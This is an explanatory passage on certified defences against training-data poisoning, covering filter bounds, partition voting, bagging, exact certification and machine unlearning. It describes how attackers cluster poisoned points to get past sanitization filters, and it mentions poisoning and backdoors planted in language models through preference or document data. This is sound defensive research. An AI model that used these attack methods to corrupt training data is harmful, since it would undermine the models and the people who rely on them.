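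If we ignore any penalty on large weights, the learner chooses the rule with the lowest total loss, so that rule's total is also at most 12. Each misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the trained classifier gets at most 12 of the 100 clean examples wrong, wherever the attacker puts the three points. If the filter accepted values from −50 to 50, the same calculation would give a limit of 153. No other comparison rule would bring the limit below 103, which is useless because there are only 100 clean examples.

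In general, for a comparison rule with parameters θ and a poisoned share ε, the limit on the average loss is

U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × the largest loss of θ on any point the filter accepts

Steinhardt and his co-authors search for the θ that minimises this limit. They find the worst acceptable point for the current θ, adjust θ to reduce the limit, and repeat. The points they find also make up an attack. If this attack causes nearly as much loss as the limit allows, neither the attack nor the limit can be improved by much.

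The limit applies to test data only if the training set is large enough for training loss to predict test loss and the filter does not discard clean examples that matter to the classifier. The proof requires a convex loss, which excludes deep networks. The calculation needs clean data, so it can help a designer compare filters but cannot certify a classifier whose training data may already contain poison.

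"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" (2017) tests support vector machines protected by two filters used together. One discards points too far from their class average, and the other discards points too far from it along the line between the two class averages. On the digits 1 and 7, none of the attacks tested raised the error above 4 per cent, even with poisoned points equal to 30 per cent of the clean set, and the certified limit was 7 per cent. On the Dogfish dataset, the corresponding figures were 4 and 10 per cent.

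IMDB, a collection of 25,000 reviews labelled as favourable or unfavourable, was far more vulnerable. Adding 3 per cent more reviews, all poisoned, raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. Each review has a feature for each of 89,527 words, most of them irrelevant to the reviewer's opinion. These irrelevant words let poisoned points vary more and still pass the filter, but they don't move the two class averages apart. The digit classes are well separated, so the same filters leave little room for harmful points. Suya and colleagues later found the same pattern without filters.

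These filters used the true class averages, which a real defender does not know. When Steinhardt and his co-authors calculated the averages from the poisoned data instead, the digits and Dogfish were still safe with up to 5 per cent of poison. With 30 per cent, the attacker could move the averages and so change which points the filters accepted, and the error rose to 40 per cent on the digits and 22 per cent on Dogfish. In the nearest-mean example, four planted points at 20 likewise raise the negative average to 12.3, and the filter then discards the honest examples at 1 and 2 and keeps all four planted ones.

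### Clustered points that pass the filters

A year later the same three researchers attacked a wider range of filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). The attacker could add poisoned points equal to at most 3 per cent of the clean data, and each filter could discard 5 per cent of each class, so a defender who discarded the right points could have removed all the poison. The attacks taken from earlier research did not get past the filters.

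Their attacks place the poisoned points close together. One filter discards a point if its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. If the attacker puts six copies of a point in the same place, each copy has five neighbours at distance zero and passes, however far the group lies from the other data. Another filter discards points that a classifier trained on all the data fits badly. The classifier may not fit a single odd point, but fitting one member of a group fits them all, so it adapts to the group and the loss on those points falls. A third filter finds the directions in which the data mainly vary and discards points with a large component outside them, but a large enough group can become one of those directions.

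Clustering does not get poisoned points past the two filters based on class averages, because 3 per cent of the points can hardly move the average of a compact class. The attacker instead searches for the most harmful positions that these filters accept. Concentrating the points does not weaken the attack. Koh and his co-authors proved that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, any parameters the attacker can produce with many different points, the attacker can also produce with copies of just two, one per class, provided the permitted region for each class is convex and fixed. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

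In the fastest method for large data sets, the attacker first picks parameters that misclassify many test examples but still fit the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for two points whose gradients at these parameters cancel the gradient of the clean data. Lu and colleagues later used the same idea against neural networks. On the Enron spam data, this method took 27 seconds to find an attack that raised the error to 17 per cent, whereas gradient ascent took 286 minutes.

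| Data set | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison, under the best filter for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

The digits remained safe, so these attacks did not contradict the 2017 certificates. They did most harm on the two text collections, for which nobody had proved a useful limit on the damage. They also show that adding filters does not necessarily improve a defence. Removing the nearest-neighbour filter and the filter based on directions of variation would not have helped the attacker, but removing the limit on distance from the class average would have allowed arbitrary damage.

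The attacker had the considerable advantage of knowing the clean data, the defence and even the test set. The poisoned messages were also only lists of word counts. A person might notice that no sensible email contains those words, but an organization that collects too much data to read cannot rely on that.

### Voting among separately trained models

A defender can also limit the influence of any one training example without identifying the poisoned ones. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into k parts, train a separate classifier on each, and predict the class with the most votes.

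A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the content of that example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder to choose the part. Adding a poisoned image therefore cannot move any other image, so it changes only one part and at most one vote. Training must be deterministic too, so they sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers.

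Suppose there are 50 parts, and an input gets 38 votes for class A and 12 for class B. Each inserted example can at best turn one vote for A into a vote for B, which reduces the lead of 26 by two. After 12 insertions the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and A still wins. A thirteenth can at most force a tie at 25 each. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so if that is A, the prediction survives 13 insertions. In symbols, the number of edits that cannot change the result is

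ρ = ⌊(n_A − n_B − t) / 2⌋

where n_A and n_B are the votes, and t is 1 if B wins ties and 0 if A does. With more than two classes, B is the rival that gives the smallest value.

An edit here means inserting or deleting one example. Altering an example counts as two edits, because it amounts to deleting the original and inserting a new version. The two versions may belong to different parts, so the alteration can change two votes. A certificate that covers 12 edits therefore covers only six altered examples.

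An attacker who can only flip labels is easier to resist. Levine and Feizi sort the images without using their labels and assign them to the parts in turn, so a false label affects only one part. They can also train a shared network to extract features from all the images, again without labels, so each of the k classifiers needs only a few labelled examples.

### What the splitting costs

Each classifier sees only a fraction of the labelled data, so its accuracy falls as the number of parts grows. But k parts can never certify more than k/2 edits, so a defender who wants large certificates needs many parts. Levine and Feizi report the number of edits at which half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified:

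| Data and kind of attack | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Edits tolerated for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST digits, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, insertions and deletions | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, insertions and deletions | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, insertions and deletions | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |
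| CIFAR-10 photographs, label flips only | 50 | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, label flips only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |

Voting works well on the digits. With the training set split into 3,000 parts, each classifier trains on about 20 images and is right only half of the time, but the vote is right 93 per cent of the time. Photographs are harder to learn from a few examples, so the defender gives up a lot of accuracy for a certificate that covers only nine edits, or about 0.02 per cent of the 50,000 training photographs. Attacks on whole networks have poisoned 3 per cent of the images, far more than this certificate covers.

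The figures for label flips are much better, but they apply only if the attacker has not tampered with any image. That assumption is reasonable if the operator took the photographs and paid strangers to label them. It would be wrong for photographs collected from the web, where whoever controls a page can change the image as well as the label.

In a test with only the digits 1 and 7, a specialized version of the method was 95.5 per cent accurate and certified every correct prediction against 5,952 false labels out of 13,007. When classes separate this clearly without labels, very few correct labels are enough to identify each class.

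### Bagging and later refinements

In bagging, each model trains on a random sample of the training set, and one example may appear in several samples, but a certificate is still possible. Suppose an attacker has changed 20 of 10,000 examples, and each model trains on 100 random draws. The chance that a sample contains none of the 20 is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the attack can affect at most about 18 per cent of all possible models. If 70 per cent of them would vote for A on clean data and 30 per cent for B, A still wins by at least 52 to 48.

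With bagging, the defender cannot train every possible model and has to estimate the vote from a limited number of them, so the certificate holds only with a chosen probability. Levine and Feizi report that their partition voting gave larger certificates for the typical image than the bagging method Jia and others developed at the same time, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) combines the two ideas by using each training example in several models according to a fixed plan. One poisoned example can now affect several votes, but there are also more votes, and the defender knows which models share data. If two models share a part of the data and one of them already votes for the class the attacker wants, poisoning that part gains the attacker only one vote. Counting such cases exactly, instead of always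 assuming the worst, can give a guarantee that covers more poisoned examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes another variant, Hash Bagging, designed to protect many predictions at once from the same poisoned training set.

Defences may not improve much without learners that need less data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate prediction takes n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. For a learner that needs 1,000 photographs and is trained on 50,000, the limit would be on the order of 50. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

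### Looking inside the models

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels it would take to change a model's vote. Ordinary partition voting assumes that one is enough, which is usually far too pessimistic.

Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 for A. Two changed votes would force a tie, so the ordinary certificate covers at most two false labels. If changing any of the seven votes for A takes at least 20 false labels in that model's part of the training data, a tie takes at least 40, and 39 cannot change the result. In practice, some votes take fewer false labels to change than others, and the attacker would choose the combination that needs the fewest. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that the defender can find this combination in a reasonable time, even with many classes.

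On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this extra information withstood up to 26.5 per cent more label flips for the median test image than 1,000 parts without it, and required training one-hundredth as many models. But the exact count applies to an idealized neural network with infinitely wide layers, whose training is mathematically equivalent to a kernel method such as a support vector machine. Networks of ordinary width required a looser bound. The result also covers only false labels, not inserted images.

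*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and Baader, 2024) keeps the normal training procedure and calculates a range containing every value that poisoned data could give each weight. Suppose a batch has 100 examples, two of which may be poisoned, and the training program limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1. Poisoning can change each of the two gradients by at most 2, so it can shift the batch average by at most 0.04. With a step size of 0.1, this widens a weight's range by up to 0.004 in each direction at every step, or up to 2 after 500 steps. Changes in the weights also change the gradients of the clean examples, which widens the range further.

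As with the proofs for decision trees, the calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones, so a failed proof is inconclusive. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds become useless after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact answers for fixed starting weights and a fixed order of training examples by writing the poisoned data, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. Such problems can take impractically long to solve, and an earlier exact method for label flips was practical only with a few hundred examples.

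Random noise in training can also support a certificate. Differentially private training, developed to protect people's data, limits each example's gradient and adds noise, so changing a few examples changes the probability of any outcome only slightly. If the classifier chooses class A with a probability of 90 per cent, and no permitted change can more than double the probability of any outcome, A stays ahead. The combined probability of the other classes can rise only from 10 to at most 20 per cent. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tightens this calculation and extends it to attackers who alter both the training data and the input to be classified, as in a backdoor attack.

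### The gap between certificates and attacks

A certificate guarantees safety up to a certain number of edits, but a model may withstand many more. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) compared certified and actual robustness in small language models trained on people's preferences between answers. An attacker manipulated 10 per cent of the preference data to make the model mention a chosen name or topic. The attack succeeded 9 to 47 per cent of the time against a single model, depending on the topic and on how much randomness the model used in writing, and at most 3 per cent of the time against a vote of 20 models trained on separate parts of the data. If the poison was spread evenly, it reached all 20 parts, so no certificate based on partitioning the data could have covered the attack.

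However, the attack was not designed for a vote. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. An attack computed against a single network hardly reduced the accuracy of a vote of 800 networks. The paper attributes this partly to the attack being optimized for the wrong target, and calls for attacks that take the partition into account. When Koh and his co-authors tested filters, the existing attacks they tried failed but attacks designed to pass the filters succeeded, which is a good reason not to treat the gap as a safety margin yet.

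### Single predictions, overall accuracy and stored weights

Steinhardt's limit, like the 1993 bound for malicious errors, applies to average loss over many inputs, so it would still hold if every error fell on the same customer. Levine and Feizi's certificate covers one input at a time, so it protects that customer's input if the vote on it has a large enough margin.

Adding up the certificates for single inputs gives a lower bound on overall accuracy. If half of the test photographs are classified correctly and certified against nine edits to the training data, accuracy on the test set cannot fall below 50 per cent under nine edits. This bound is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can choose a different set of nine edits for every photograph. A real attacker has to choose one set for all of them, and will probably do less damage. The certificate for a photograph also doesn't cover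 the same photograph with a backdoor trigger added, because the models vote separately on that input. A defender can calculate a certificate for the altered photograph too, but it is worthless if the models would misclassify that photograph even without poisoned data.

None of these certificates covers changes to the parameters after training, because they count only edits to the training data. Someone who overwrites the weights of all 50 models can produce any result without poisoning any examples. Voting may still help a little, since corrupting one separately stored model changes only one vote. But in the version for label flips, all the models use the same feature extractor, and one damaged weight there could change every vote. Defending against parameter changes requires memory protection and checks on the stored weights.

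### Repair by unlearning

An operator who discovers poisoned examples after training can delete them and retrain from scratch, but this can take a great deal of computation for a large network. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model with less computation.

Removing a planted example's effect is easy for some classifiers. In the nearest-mean example, the poisoned negative average of 6.5 comes from four examples with a sum of 26. Subtracting the planted 20 and dividing by the three remaining examples gives 2, exactly what retraining would produce. A neural network stores no such sum, and each training step starts from weights that earlier steps have already changed, so the effect of one example becomes mixed with that of all the examples that follow. Most unlearning methods for networks therefore adjust the poisoned weights to try to bring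 them close to the retrained ones.

Machine unlearning has had mixed results at best. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) swapped some labels between pairs of classes, such as "cat" and "truck", in the training data of an image network that was 87 per cent accurate without poison. The methods it tested recovered part of the lost accuracy when given the correct labels, but none removed the effect completely. Pawelczyk and colleagues stated a stronger conclusion in the title of their 2024 paper, *Machine unlearning fails to remove data poisoning attacks*.

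Results in later tests were less uniform. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and assumed that the operator knew exactly which examples were poisoned. One method preserved the network's accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000, or 10 per cent of the training set. Another, which also pushes many weights towards zero, gave the best balance between removing the poison and keeping the network useful. Success varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings, so an operator could not know in advance that a method would work.

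Operators seldom know all of the poisoned examples, so even retraining without the known ones can fail. If an attacker plants 500 documents and the operator finds half of them, 250 remain, which was enough to plant a backdoor in the language models that Souly and colleagues trained. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes an unlearning method for removing a trigger when only some of the poisoned examples are known. The method lowered the model's accuracy by 1.41 per cent on average, compared with 5.68 per cent for the method it was based on. Unlearning may have an advantage over retraining here, because it can weaken the effect of features that the known examples share with those nobody has found.

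*Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to trace a model's wrong behaviour back to the training examples responsible, then retrains without them. An attacker may also try to slow down the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned examples that do this to unlearning methods that carry a formal guarantee, so the operator loses much of the time those methods were meant to save.

Partition voting reduces the computation needed for retraining. If an operator finds 12 poisoned examples in a training set split into 50 parts, those examples lie in at most 12 of the parts. The operator can delete the examples and retrain only the models for the affected parts, and the result is the same as if they had never been there. With a single network, the same guarantee would require repeating the whole training.
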